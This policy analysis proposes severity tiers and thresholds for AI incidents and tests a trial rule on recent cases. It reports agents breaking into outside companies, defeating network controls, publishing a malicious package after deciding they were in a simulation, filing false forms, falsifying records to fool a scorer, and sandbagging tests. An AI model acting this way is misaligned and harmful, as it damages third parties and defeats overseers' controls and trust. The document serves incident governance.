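The instructions an agent received are of limited use in choosing a tier. Anthropic had told Claude to attack a target and wrongly told it that it had no internet access. The real companies that Claude attacked had not agreed to either instruction. If careless instructions lowered the tier, a developer could improve its record by writing vaguer ones. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, notes that Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some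 of the failures. This is a reason to record the instructions as a cause.

The user's instructions help determine what kind of event occurred. If a user tells an agent to steal from a bank's customers and it does, the event is hazardous help. If the user asks for a summary of the bank's public accounts and the agent breaks into the bank's systems to get better figures, the event is an unintended agent action.

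**Persistence** is more revealing. Anthropic uses the word for cases where Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", and says it describes most of the October behaviour. It ranges from trying a broken link three times, which is acceptable, to evading a limit on web access, which crosses a boundary. The July agents went further when they defeated OpenAI's network controls soon after OpenAI had repaired them. A rule could count persistence only when an agent gets past a deliberately imposed control.

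A related sign is whether an agent continues after it recognises that its target is real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, first reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. This evidence is valuable for an investigation but too unreliable to decide a tier, because it depends on what a model happens to write down. If tiers depended on it, an attack by a model that didn't write out its reasoning could be classified as less severe than one by a model that did.

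**Time unnoticed** is a poor measure of severity in these cases. The worst event was discovered fastest because Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, and the January intrusion went undiscovered until August. Long delays matter because they give damage time to grow and show that monitoring failed, but a spam message that sits unread for two months does not become more dangerous. Delay would suit a Tier 3 indicator for every event, with a higher severity score if the agent remained active during that time.

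**Reversibility** depends on what escaped. A government office can discard an incomplete application, and a company can replace a stolen password. But Hugging Face and OpenAI cannot be sure of recovering every copy of private data, because the agents put some of it in public repositories while moving it. Deleting the malicious package did not help the 15 systems that had already run it. A rule should therefore be based on whether the victim can be restored to its earlier position, including the secrecy of its data, rather than on whether someone has removed the agent.

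**Sensitivity of the target** can make a small action serious. A false tip about a murder takes the same effort as a false restaurant review, but the tip could lead detectives to question an innocent person. A system can also be sensitive because many people depend on it. Tampering with Hugging Face's public files, for example, could have caused harm far beyond the company. Almost any organisation can call itself sensitive after an incident, so a short list written in advance would reduce disputes. It would cover services such as hospitals, emergency lines, courts and widely used software registries.

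METR wants to know more than these six features cover. The Decoder lists questions METR would ask after an incident, including whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions are important, but they take time to answer. The July investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse the transcripts, and found that about 7% contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications all appeared to be small and meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. A company has to classify an event before it can have these answers, although it could revise the tier later.

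### What loss-of-control scales would assign

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides loss of control over AI into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, based on how severe the outcome is and how long it lasts.

The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a deviation, the scale's mildest degree, because the damage was limited and the agents lost their access within days. The visa applications and the police tip could not rank any higher. Because the scale has to leave room for lasting catastrophes, it puts nearly every incident so far at the bottom. This is reasonable for judging how close society is to disaster, but a Tier 1 definition has to distinguish a break-in from a faulty visa application.

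*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts incidents into three severity classes by the response they need. The July attack would fit one of the lower classes, since OpenAI had to stop the tests and shut down a family of models, but nobody had to shut down power infrastructure. The police tip needed no emergency response by the time Anthropic found it. An accident count should still be able to include events that ended before anyone noticed them.

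The US government's category of "control incident" could cover both the visa applications and the break-in, but has no levels to distinguish them.

Anthropic rated the October cases "significantly less severe" than its earlier incidents in terms of alignment and security. The ranking is convincing, because the earlier cases involved stolen credentials and access to live data. But an outsider cannot apply the same judgement to another company's incident without knowing how much weight Anthropic gave each factor.

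### When luck limits the damage

The Hugging Face break-in did little lasting damage for several reasons. The agents were looking for clues about a test, not trying to destroy anything or make money. Hugging Face detected them and shut them out. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the identified main coordinators, also ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why.

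The only barrier against the attack was the response by Hugging Face, the victim. OpenAI had not planned the timing of the runs' end as a safeguard. It is harder to judge whether the agents' narrow aim counts as a barrier, because training might have made them unwilling to do worse. The METR and Redwood investigation did not examine whether they would have done worse, and a developer should not get a lower tier for restraint that nobody has tested.

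The strongest reason to let small damage lower the tier is that almost any event could have been worse. A reviewer can imagine the false tip leading to a wrongful arrest, or a visa form delaying an urgent case. Classifying events by the worst imaginable outcome would fill the top tier with minor mistakes, and reviewers would disagree about how far to speculate.

A better test is what the agent gained the ability to do. At Hugging Face, agents could run commands on production servers and change private code. Those are facts about the event, so a reviewer does not have to predict what the agents might have done next. On the police site, Claude could do only what any member of the public could, and the site had a way of dealing with junk. Under this test, the two events would differ greatly in severity even if neither had caused any damage.

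A rule should list what the agent could read, alter, delete or pass on, because two different levels of power might both appear in a summary as "administrator access". OpenAI reports that in one group of Hugging Face's machines, the agents had access equivalent to an administrator's but could only read an inventory. In another, they created a program with deep access to the underlying machine. Only the second kind of access clearly let them change the system.

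Waiting for damage would also make the count depend heavily on chance. Suppose that one unauthorised intrusion in 20 causes serious harm, and that the industry has ten independent intrusions a year. The chance that none of the ten causes serious harm is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%,

so a count based on harm would be zero in most years, even if the barriers were failing ten times a year.

Unintended harm should still be able to raise an event's tier. Claude did not aim its malicious package at the security company, but the company lost its credentials anyway. An AI rule could follow RP 754, in which harm can raise an event's tier but a lack of harm cannot lower it. Limited damage would lower only the severity score, so the break-in would score well below an attack that had shut down a hospital, even if both were Tier 1.

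## Setting severity thresholds without a released quantity

An agent that alters one outside server for a minute and an agent that controls a thousand servers for a week have both entered systems without permission. A Tier 1 rule needs a severity threshold somewhere between them. For chemicals, API uses a threshold quantity, such as 25 kg of a particular gas within an hour. AI incidents release no material to weigh, so developers need another measure of severity.

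### What a threshold quantity does

A threshold quantity uses the mass released as a rough measure of the harm a release could have caused, regardless of the harm it did cause. A cloud of toxic gas that drifts over an empty field could have killed people if the wind had blown the other way.

An engineer can also estimate the released quantity soon after the event from the size of the hole, the pressure in the pipe and how long the leak lasted. This estimate is often available before doctors know how badly anyone was hurt.

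Finally, a quantity threshold leaves little to judgement, since two engineers with the same readings should get nearly the same answer. API's committee did have to judge how dangerous each gas is, but it did so when it wrote the classes, before anyone knew which company would have the next leak.

For AI, a substitute for released quantity should therefore reflect potential harm, be measurable within days and give different reviewers the same result. Regulators in other fields have also had to grade the severity of events that can't be measured by weight, and their rules can be judged by the same three criteria.

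### A list of events that always count

The simplest substitute for a released quantity is a list of events that must always be reported. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, list four diseases considered dangerous enough for this rule. *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*, a World Health Organization brief, explains that a country must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the circumstances. The country doesn't have to count the sick or predict how far the disease will spread.

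The list does well on all three tests. One case of smallpox indicates a possible epidemic, a laboratory can confirm it quickly, and two laboratories should rarely disagree. But a list covers only dangers already recognised. According to Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB*, governments have since agreed to require reports of clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which would cover an outbreak like the start of COVID-19.

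For other events, WHO asks health officials four questions:

- Could the event do serious damage to public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary?
- Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

Two yes answers make the event notifiable. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO.

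Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the four questions on 175 past events. One investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator's answers flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts judged to be of international concern, and 80 of the other 129.

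The four questions differed widely in reliability. The investigator's answers matched the experts' view 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions but only 49.7% of the time on seriousness, about the rate expected by chance. The study may exaggerate the problem because the investigator applied the criteria rigidly, while real officials also consider context. Still, AI rules could have the same problem, since the EU AI Act relies on the word "serious" and the US federal definition of a control incident relies on "significant".

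Edelstein and colleagues defend the false alarms because missing an epidemic would do far more harm than reading an unnecessary report. This is a good argument for a broad duty to notify, but a weaker one for a broad Tier 1 definition if each Tier 1 event leads to an outside investigation. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged events would then have led to an investigation that the experts thought unnecessary.

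A list of AI incidents would need entries about as easy to confirm as a case of smallpox. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) summarise the escalation rule with immediate triggers for stolen weights, help with weapons and loss of control. They suggest choosing measurable proxies for vague terms before incidents occur. For loss of control, one proxy could be that the developer has ordered an agent to shut down and cannot confirm that every copy has stopped. Engineers could check this without agreeing on what "control" means.

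### Counting the barriers that are left

Nuclear regulators can grade failures that released nothing using the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). It has seven levels. According to the European Nuclear Society, each is about ten times as severe as the one below.

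Assessors look at the effect on people and the environment, at the plant's radiological barriers, and at defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that one failure is not enough to cause an accident. According to an older IAEA leaflet, an event gets the highest level it reaches on any of these three criteria.

To grade a loss of defence in depth, assessors start with the worst accident that could have happened if every layer had failed, and then count the layers that were left. At a fuel-processing plant where the worst accident would reach level 5 or higher, an event starts at level 3 if one layer or none was left, level 2 if two were left, and level 1 if three were left. The 1989 fire at the Vandellós nuclear power station in Spain, which disabled safety systems without releasing radioactive material, has a level 3 rating.

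This substitute reflects potential harm better than the others because it combines how bad an accident could have been with how close the plant came to having one. AI developers could also apply it quickly, since they should know within days which barriers an agent got past.

Agreement between reviewers would be harder to get, because a count of layers reveals little unless the layers are independent. Suppose an agent has three barriers left to defeat and one chance in a hundred of getting past each. If the barriers are independent, its chance of getting past all three is

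0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

But if the model has one chance in a thousand of finding an administrator's password that opens all three barriers, the overall chance is at least a thousand times higher. A developer could honestly report three remaining barriers when it effectively has one. An AI version would therefore have to count barriers that share a password, a server or a monitoring tool as a single barrier.

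An AI rule should not copy the INES limit on events that only degrade defence in depth, which can never rate above level 3 however close they came to an accident. The limit suits the purpose of INES, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual* describes as promptly telling the public how significant an event is. A level 7 rating for an event that harmed nobody would cause needless fear. The duty to notify other countries depends on a separate treaty test of whether radioactive material could cross a border. An AI scheme could make the same separation by letting a failed barrier put an event in Tier 1 while reserving the highest severity scores for actual harm.

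### People, hours and money

Financial regulators combine several measures. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a computer incident at a bank or other financial firm is normally "major" if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of these thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 |
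| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for an important function |
| Geographical spread | Two or more EU countries |
| Data | A loss that harms the firm's business aims or its ability to comply with regulation |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from clients |
| Cost | More than EUR 100,000 |

The two client limits make the rule work for firms of different sizes. A bank with 50,000 clients passes the threshold when an incident affects more than 5,000 of them, while a bank with 20 million clients passes it at 100,000, or 0.5%. Even if it passes no other threshold, an incident is major under DORA if an intruder maliciously gets into systems that support a critical service and the access may lead to data loss.

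A firm can count or estimate most of the measures within days, so reviewers should usually agree. But apart from the breach trigger, they mainly measure consequences, so they could miss a theft of weights that had not yet caused harm. The 24-hour limit is also too long for AI agents, since agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

The EU's Seveso III directive on major chemical accidents multiplies people by time. An accident is notifiable if the authorities evacuate people or keep them indoors for more than two hours and the number of people times the number of hours is at least 500. For example, 100 people who leave home for five hours make

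100 × 5 = 500 person-hours,

which is just enough. The limit for cutting off drinking water, electricity, gas or telephones is 1,000 person-hours. The directive has other triggers too, including deaths and the amount of a substance released.

Person-hours of evacuation are easy to calculate and hard to dispute. They also capture some potential harm, because officials often evacuate people who turn out to have been safe. The closest AI equivalent may be the precautions that outsiders take after a breach, such as replacing passwords or taking systems offline. A developer could count the organisations that had to do this within a few days. But the count would be higher if the victims were more cautious, so it should include only organisations that acted on the recommendation of an official or an independent security team.

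Multiplying people by hours also treats very different experiences as equal. A family of five that cannot go home for 100 hours adds as much to the total as 100 people who wait five hours in a school hall. That is tolerable in a rule that only decides whether to report an accident, but it would be a poor way to decide which of two accidents was worse.

### Five levels of harm

AI researchers already have a scale that covers many kinds of harm, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*. Reviewers score an incident from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic harm) on each of ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, loss of privacy and harm to democratic norms. The categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the MIT AI Risk Repository added measurable criteria.

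The scale's breadth is useful, because an incident can score highly without killing anyone or costing a billion dollars. But it only measures harm that has already happened. An earlier CSET scale, which the AI Incident Database still displays, was meant to cover potential harm too, so it also counted harm that "nearly occurred". Reviewers using it have to decide how close an incident must come to causing harm before it counts.

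The evidence on whether reviewers agree when scoring harm is discouraging. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on all ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of scores. Their agreement was 0.31, usually interpreted as "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pilot was small, and the reviewers often had to work from incomplete reports. Several AI models agreed with the reviewers' final, jointly settled scores at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard.

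If Tier 1 begins at level 4 of a five-level severity scale, reviewers who disagree over whether an event is a 3 or a 4 will put it in different tiers. Such a scale is therefore better suited to comparing events after an investigation than to classifying them in the first few days.

### Combining hazard class and extent

None of these substitutes works alone. RP 754 combines an amount with a hazard class to set its thresholds, and an AI rule could similarly combine the class of the model with the extent of the event, measured in copies, users, systems or hours.

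The class could come from the capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks. The table below uses the names of OpenAI's two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any existing standard.

| What escaped | Measure of extent | Tier 1 threshold for a Critical model | Tier 1 threshold for a High model | Tier 1 threshold for a less capable model |
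|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full copies in unauthorised hands | 1 | 1 | None |
| Access to a restricted model | Unauthorised users × hours of use | 100 user-hours | 1,000 user-hours | None |
| Agent actions | Outside systems under the agent's control × hours | 10 system-hours | 100 system-hours | 1,000 system-hours |

One stolen copy of the weights meets the threshold for both dangerous classes because the thief can make unlimited copies. As in the smallpox entry, the outcome in this row depends only on the class. For access to a restricted model, the thresholds would supplement the rule that evidence of an attack, or missing logs, moves an event to Tier 1. They would cover cases where many outsiders used a model heavily but nobody could prove what they did with the results.

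The table has no row for hazardous help because the number of recipients is a poor measure of danger. Assessing such help still requires evidence about the recipient and rules for grouping many smaller harms.

**A worked example** shows how the row for agent actions would operate. Suppose an agent breaks into another company and controls eight servers for five hours. Its extent is

8 systems × 5 hours = 40 system-hours.

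If the Tier 2 threshold is a tenth of the Tier 1 threshold, as it is for most chemical releases, the result depends on which model was running the agent.

| Class of model | Tier 1 threshold | Tier 2 threshold | Result for 40 system-hours | When eight servers would reach Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 1 | Tier 1 | In the second hour |
| High | 100 | 10 | Tier 2 | In the thirteenth hour |
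| Less capable | 1,000 | 100 | Below Tier 2 | After about five days |

The threshold falls as the class rises because a more capable agent can do more damage per hour of access. The steps are tenfold, roughly like those between INES levels, but nobody has measured whether a Critical model is ten times as dangerous as a High one in this situation.

Any part of an hour that an agent spends on a system should count as a whole hour, because agents work fast. Suppose an agent copies the passwords from 500 servers and spends one minute on each. The total is 500 system-hours with rounding, which is enough for Tier 1 with either a Critical or a High model. It would be about 8 system-hours without rounding, which is below Tier 1 even for a Critical model.

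Counting system-hours reflects potential harm better than a repair bill does, because the count does not depend on what the agent did with its access. It works less well when one system matters much more than others. Controlling a hospital's main server for an hour scores one system-hour, the same as controlling a hobbyist's website for an hour. One remedy is to use the thresholds for Critical models whenever the target is on the list of sensitive services, and to classify any control of the most essential services, such as emergency lines, as Tier 1.

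The speed of measurement depends on logs. If nobody knows when the agent got in, the reviewer could assume the earliest time it could have. This follows the industrial practice of making the stricter assumption about an overnight leak.

Reviewers would also need a definition of "system". A single cloud account can create thousands of temporary machines in a day, and an agent might create more itself. Reviewers could count only the machines the victim was already running when the agent arrived, so that the total would not grow when the agent started new ones. Consequence triggers would still have to cover damage done through the new machines.

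API used computer models of how gas spreads when it set its thresholds for indoor releases. AI researchers have no comparable model of how damage grows with access. They could test different thresholds on past incidents and compare the results with independent experts' judgements, much as Edelstein and colleagues did with outbreaks. However, that study had 175 events, and there are still too few well-documented AI break-ins to support precise numbers.

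### Who decides a model's class

A table like this is only as reliable as its classes, which each developer defines for itself. OpenAI uses High and Critical. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" separately for each kind of risk, while Anthropic's 2025 policy tied capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", which are sets of safeguards. Developers have no agreed way to convert between these schemes, so the same break-in could be Tier 1 at one company and Tier 2 at another. A company may also have to decide a model's class when the answer is most embarrassing, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI's July models had reached Critical.

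This problem is much smaller under RP 754, because companies mostly look up a chemical's hazard in a shared international system. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found growing interest in AI thresholds in documents from the 2024 summit of governments in Seoul, but there is not yet a common scale. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute could assign the classes instead. They would need early access to each model, including those the developer never plans to release, and enough staff to retest each one after important updates.

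The computing power used in training is a more objective measure. SB 53 already defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ basic mathematical operations. The developer can calculate that figure before anyone tests the model, and the result is hard to dispute. But it is a crude measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The SB 53 threshold also puts nearly all the models that matter in a single class.

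Computing power would work better as a default. A model above the limit would count as High until an outside tester put it in another class. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate with testing, since those that refused could not claim the higher thresholds for less capable models. The default would miss small models that turned out to be dangerous, so tests would still need to be able to raise a model's class.

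Even independent tests can be wrong. If the threshold changes tenfold between classes, placing a Critical model in the High class lets an agent accumulate ten times as many system-hours before the event becomes Tier 1. The event in the example, at 40 system-hours, would then be classed as Tier 2 instead of Tier 1. Researchers have also found that some models can deliberately underperform in tests of their abilities (sandbagging), which chemicals cannot do.

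Assigning a model to the higher class whenever tests cannot rule it out would prevent many of these errors. But as tests become less able to rule out dangerous abilities, most new models may end up in the top class, and the table will no longer distinguish between them.

The event can provide better evidence of a model's abilities than the tests did. An agent that finds unknown flaws and breaks into a well-defended company has shown an ability that its developer may have missed. A rule could therefore let this evidence raise the model's class for that event, but never lower it. This could fairly be called hindsight, but it is limited because it relies on what the model did rather than a guess about what it might have done.

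A model can also be dangerous in one subject and harmless in another. The severity threshold for a break-in by an agent should depend on the model's class for hacking or autonomy, even if the model is Critical for biology. The threshold for a theft of weights should depend on the model's highest class in any subject, because the thief can use all of the model's abilities.

### Harms that money does not measure

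Extent captures potential harm, but a Tier 1 rule also needs thresholds for harm that has already happened. These are most often set in money. A refinery fire is Tier 1 at $100,000 of direct damage, DORA's limit is EUR 100,000, and the threshold in California's SB 53 is more than $1 billion of property damage when nobody is hurt. The SB 53 figure is ten thousand times the refinery figure, so choosing money as the unit does not settle how much harm is serious.

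Monetary thresholds also leave out many of the harms AI can do to people. A chatbot may deepen a user's delusions without causing financial loss, and large numbers of false news reports may mislead voters without damaging property. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) distinguishes tangible harm, which people can observe directly, from intangible harm. Data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse. Rule-makers who want clear thresholds will therefore tend to set them for injuries and repair bills, and may leave out psychological and civic harm because it is difficult to count.

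A Tier 1 decision has to come within days, which is too soon to put a price on everything that was harmed, as courts take years to do when they award damages.

Separate scales avoid most of this problem. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the MIT scale is meant to compare severity within one type of harm and does not treat a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical injury. A Tier 1 rule could combine separate scales as INES does, by taking the highest result. Each harm would have its own limit, and exceeding any one would make the event Tier 1. Some limits could come from existing rules, such as 1,000 person-hours without an essential service, or 100,000 people whose private data an agent exposed.

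An event could still cause moderate harm of several kinds without reaching the limit for any one of them, as the Grok images did on the five-level scale. One solution, based on DORA's requirement to pass two thresholds, is to classify an event as Tier 1 if it reaches level 4 for one type of harm or level 3 for at least two. This still compares unlike harms to some extent, since a level 3 counts the same for every type. But it requires much less from reviewers than adding up scores or converting them into money, and people could argue about the combinations before an incident instead of after it.

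A threshold for psychological harm could be based on the number of people affected, as long as doctors or researchers had agreed in advance on what to count. Signs of psychosis in a conversation are not a diagnosis, so they would be better suited to starting a review than to classifying an event as Tier 1. Civic harm is harder to measure because nobody can establish within a few days whether false articles changed an election. A threshold could instead measure the extent of an agent's actions, since reviewers can count how many articles it published or how many false reports it sent to the police.

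The same number of victims can also mean different amounts of harm. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* lists children, refugees and elderly people among the vulnerable groups whose exposure makes an outbreak more serious. Gomez and Machado found no practical way to make a similar adjustment on AI harm scales. A reviewer who adjusted each case would bring back the judgement that thresholds are meant to remove. A simpler solution is to set a fixed, lower threshold for children and perhaps a few other groups, although the developer might need sensitive information about its users to apply it.

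### Testing for irreversibility

Two events can affect the same number of people but differ greatly in severity because the harm from one is permanent. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it cannot make published secrets private again. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes irreversibility only for disruptions of critical infrastructure, and SB 53 does not mention it.

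Irreversibility is hard to put in a threshold because it has no natural unit. Seveso III partly solves this for environmental damage by using land area. An accident is notifiable if it causes permanent or long-term damage to at least half a hectare of protected habitat, or ten hectares of more widespread habitat. A surveyor can measure the area, but someone still has to judge whether the damage will last.

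The framework that Gomez and Machado describe goes further by dividing recovery into four steps:

1. Can someone stop the process that is causing harm?
2. Can the responsible company regain control of the system?
3. Can engineers restore the technical systems to their earlier state?
4. Can society recover what it lost, such as trust in an institution?

At each step, a reviewer estimates the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover. The result, called *D*, runs from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. Suppose an agent corrupts 10,000 customer records and the company restores 9,500 of them. Then

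*D* = 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05.

The calculation is clear when there is something to count. But if the agent also published all the records, secrecy would be completely lost even if the company restored every file. For public trust, any value of *D* would be little more than an opinion.

The framework starts with the worst value that the early evidence allows and revises it later. There is a good economic argument for this. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping other options open is beneficial when an action may do permanent damage and better information is on the way. Treating an incident as minor too soon can waste the time in which someone could have limited the damage. The drawback is that nearly every incident looks irreversible on the first day, when nobody knows much about it.

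A Tier 1 rule could limit that problem by deciding the tier from the first two steps alone. The developer can usually find out within days whether an agent has stopped and whether anyone else still holds its passwords or a copy of the model. The other two steps may take months or years, so they should affect only the severity score, which reviewers can revise. For example, a Tier 2 event would become Tier 1 if the developer could not show within 72 hours of discovery that it had stopped the process and regained control.

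Starting from Tier 2 matters because almost every event has some permanent effect. A leaked email can't be made private again, for example, so without a minimum level of severity, a single embarrassing message could count as a Tier 1 event.

The threshold uses the words "could not show" because the developer should have to produce evidence that it is back in control, such as logs that the agent could not have altered and confirmation from the victim that the stolen passwords no longer work. If a declaration were enough, an optimistic developer could keep an event out of Tier 1.

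## A trial Tier 1 rule applied to recent incidents

This section combines the triggers and limits discussed so far into a short rule and tests it on seven incidents from 2025 and 2026. The rule is an illustration, and no company or regulator uses it.

An event is Tier 1 if something crossed a boundary the developer had set and at least one of these conditions holds:

1. **Serious consequence.** Someone dies, a hospital admits someone, outsiders bear more than $1 million in costs, or an official orders an emergency measure to protect people from the event.
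2. **Listed breach.** One of these four things happens:
   - an outsider obtains the full weights of a High or Critical model;
   - outsiders use a Critical model without the safeguards its class requires;
   - a model gives substantial help with a weapon or a cyberattack to a user who turns out to be malicious;
   - an agent enters an outsider's computer system without permission.
3. **Large extent.** The event exceeds one of the limits in the table below.

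| What the reviewer counts | Tier 1 limit |
|---|---|
| Outside systems under an agent's control × hours | 10 for a Critical model, 100 for a High one, 1,000 for a less capable one |
| False or unauthorised submissions through public forms | 1,000 |
| Real people shown in abusive images | 10,000 people, or 100 children |

The boundary can be a sandbox, a filter, a release plan or a usage rule. If a shared minimum standard requires a boundary, the Tier 1 rule treats the developer as having set it. Otherwise a developer could avoid Tier 1 events by setting no boundaries.

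The last of the four breaches is deliberately crude. It covers any unauthorised entry, however long the agent stays, because entry is easier to confirm than how long the agent controlled each machine.

### Results for seven incidents

| Incident | Tier 1? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Agents entered another company's servers without permission |
| Actions of 19 July at OpenAI | No | Agents took over only OpenAI's own systems |
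| Visa applications | No | 20 submissions through a public form, against a limit of 1,000 |
| Philadelphia police tip | No | One submission, which never reached an investigator |
| Intrusion into Anthropic's business systems | No | No weights, model access, dangerous output or agent action escaped |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Yes | Claude helped a hostile group carry out cyberattacks |
| Grok images | Yes | The number of people shown |

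The Grok result depends on an estimate, because nobody has published the number of different people in the images. If all of the roughly 3 million sexualised images showed real people, each person would have to appear in an average of at least 300 images for the total to stay within the limit of 10,000 people. For the estimated 23,000 images of children, the corresponding average would be 230 images per child. Both averages seem implausibly high. The result also requires reviewers to treat the images as one event. The same was true of Gomez and colleagues' own rule, under which the images did not trigger immediate escalation and qualified only after the team grouped them.

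The result for 19 July is the hardest to accept. Agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine, but the event falls below Tier 1 because every system belonged to OpenAI. One remedy is to list a fifth breach, for when an agent obtains credentials that could disable the monitoring or containment of a developer's agents. The event would then be Tier 1, because the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool. Even under the existing rule, the event would be Tier 1 if any of the secrets gave access to a High or Critical model's weights and OpenAI could not use its logs to rule out that the weights were copied.

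The visa applications and the police tip raise the question of what counts as an "emergency measure". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026), the Trump administration responded by demanding stricter incident reporting and corrective action. That response was official, but it was meant to prevent and expose future incidents and did not protect anyone from the forms already submitted. If political reactions counted, the tier would depend partly on press coverage.

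Several incidents outside the table would also be Tier 1 under the rule. Fischer and Presta report that an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Anthropic found four intrusions in its own cybersecurity tests. In one, an internal model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application, according to Fortune (2026).

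But the entry trigger is too broad, because it would also cover the server incident that Anthropic disclosed in October and rated as much less severe. A narrower trigger could require that the agent reached private data or gained the power to change the system. Outsiders cannot tell whether the server incident would meet it, because Anthropic withheld details at the affected organisations' request and to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities.

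### Removing the breach triggers and changing the limits

The next table shows how removing the four listed breaches affects the seven results, first with the original limits and then with limits ten times lower or higher. These include the $1 million limit for outside costs.

| Incident | Full rule | No breach triggers | No breach triggers, limits ten times lower | No breach triggers, limits ten times higher |
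|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Unclear |
| Actions of 19 July | No | No | No | No |
| Visa applications | No | No | No | No |
| Police tip | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic business systems | No | No | No | No |
| Espionage campaign | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Grok images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

For Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers and spent about 60 hours inside the company's systems. Since any part of an hour counts as a whole one, the total is at least 41 system-hours. It is at most

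41 × 60 = 2,460 system-hours.

If the models belong in the High class, the limit is 100, and the agents very likely passed it, since they only had to hold each server for an average of about two and a half hours. If the limit is 1,000, they had to hold each server for an average of about 24 hours, and a reviewer would have to check the logs to find out whether they did.

Whether the espionage campaign counts as Tier 1 depends much more on the breach triggers. Without them, a reviewer would need to know how much the attack cost the victims, but Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. If the limit were $100,000, the combined cost of investigating several break-ins at large organisations would probably reach it.

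If the breach triggers stay in the rule, changing the limits tenfold could affect only the Grok result, so for these incidents the choice of triggers matters more than the exact limits. The visa applications are far from any limit tested, since the limit on submissions would have to fall fiftyfold for 20 forms to reach it.

This is a weak test of the rule, partly because its limits were set after the incidents, so a good fit to these cases is little evidence that the limits would suit the next one. Also, none of the seven incidents was a theft of weights, which is the event for which a breach trigger matters most.

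### Who assigns the tier, and when

Classifying an event may take information from both the developer, which usually sees the breach, and the outsiders who see the harm. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it but not who. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not connect them to the attack until 20 July, so neither company could have classified the event on its own before then.

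Leaving the decision to victims would fail for a different reason. According to Fortune, none of the organisations that Claude broke into during Anthropic's tests had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them. The harm from the Grok images, by contrast, was public, and outside researchers could count the images without xAI's help.

Under a workable arrangement, either side could open a case. The developer would then assign a provisional tier within 72 hours of discovery, the reporting deadline in the New York and Illinois laws. It would use the stricter assumption wherever a fact was missing. An independent reviewer would later confirm or change the tier.

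OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach shows why the first tier decision should not wait for a full investigation. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. A provisional tier would have let it report the unauthorised entry at once and add further findings later.

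The 72-hour deadline also needs a clear starting point. US Rep. Casar points out in a letter to Anthropic that an internal team at OpenAI had observed the agents' unauthorised communication as early as late May, but nobody escalated its significance. If the deadline ran from the day senior managers understood an event, poor internal communication would give a company more time. It should run from the day any employee or monitoring tool first records the sign that later leads to the classification.

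Companies will learn some facts months late, however quickly they act. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and disclosed three incidents a week later. But it came across the January intrusion only because it was assembling material for METR in August, according to its September assessment.

A Tier 1 count should assign that intrusion to January, when it happened, not to August. The January figure would then rise seven months after the month ended. Figures for recent months would always be provisional, and an apparent improvement could disappear as companies found more incidents from those months.

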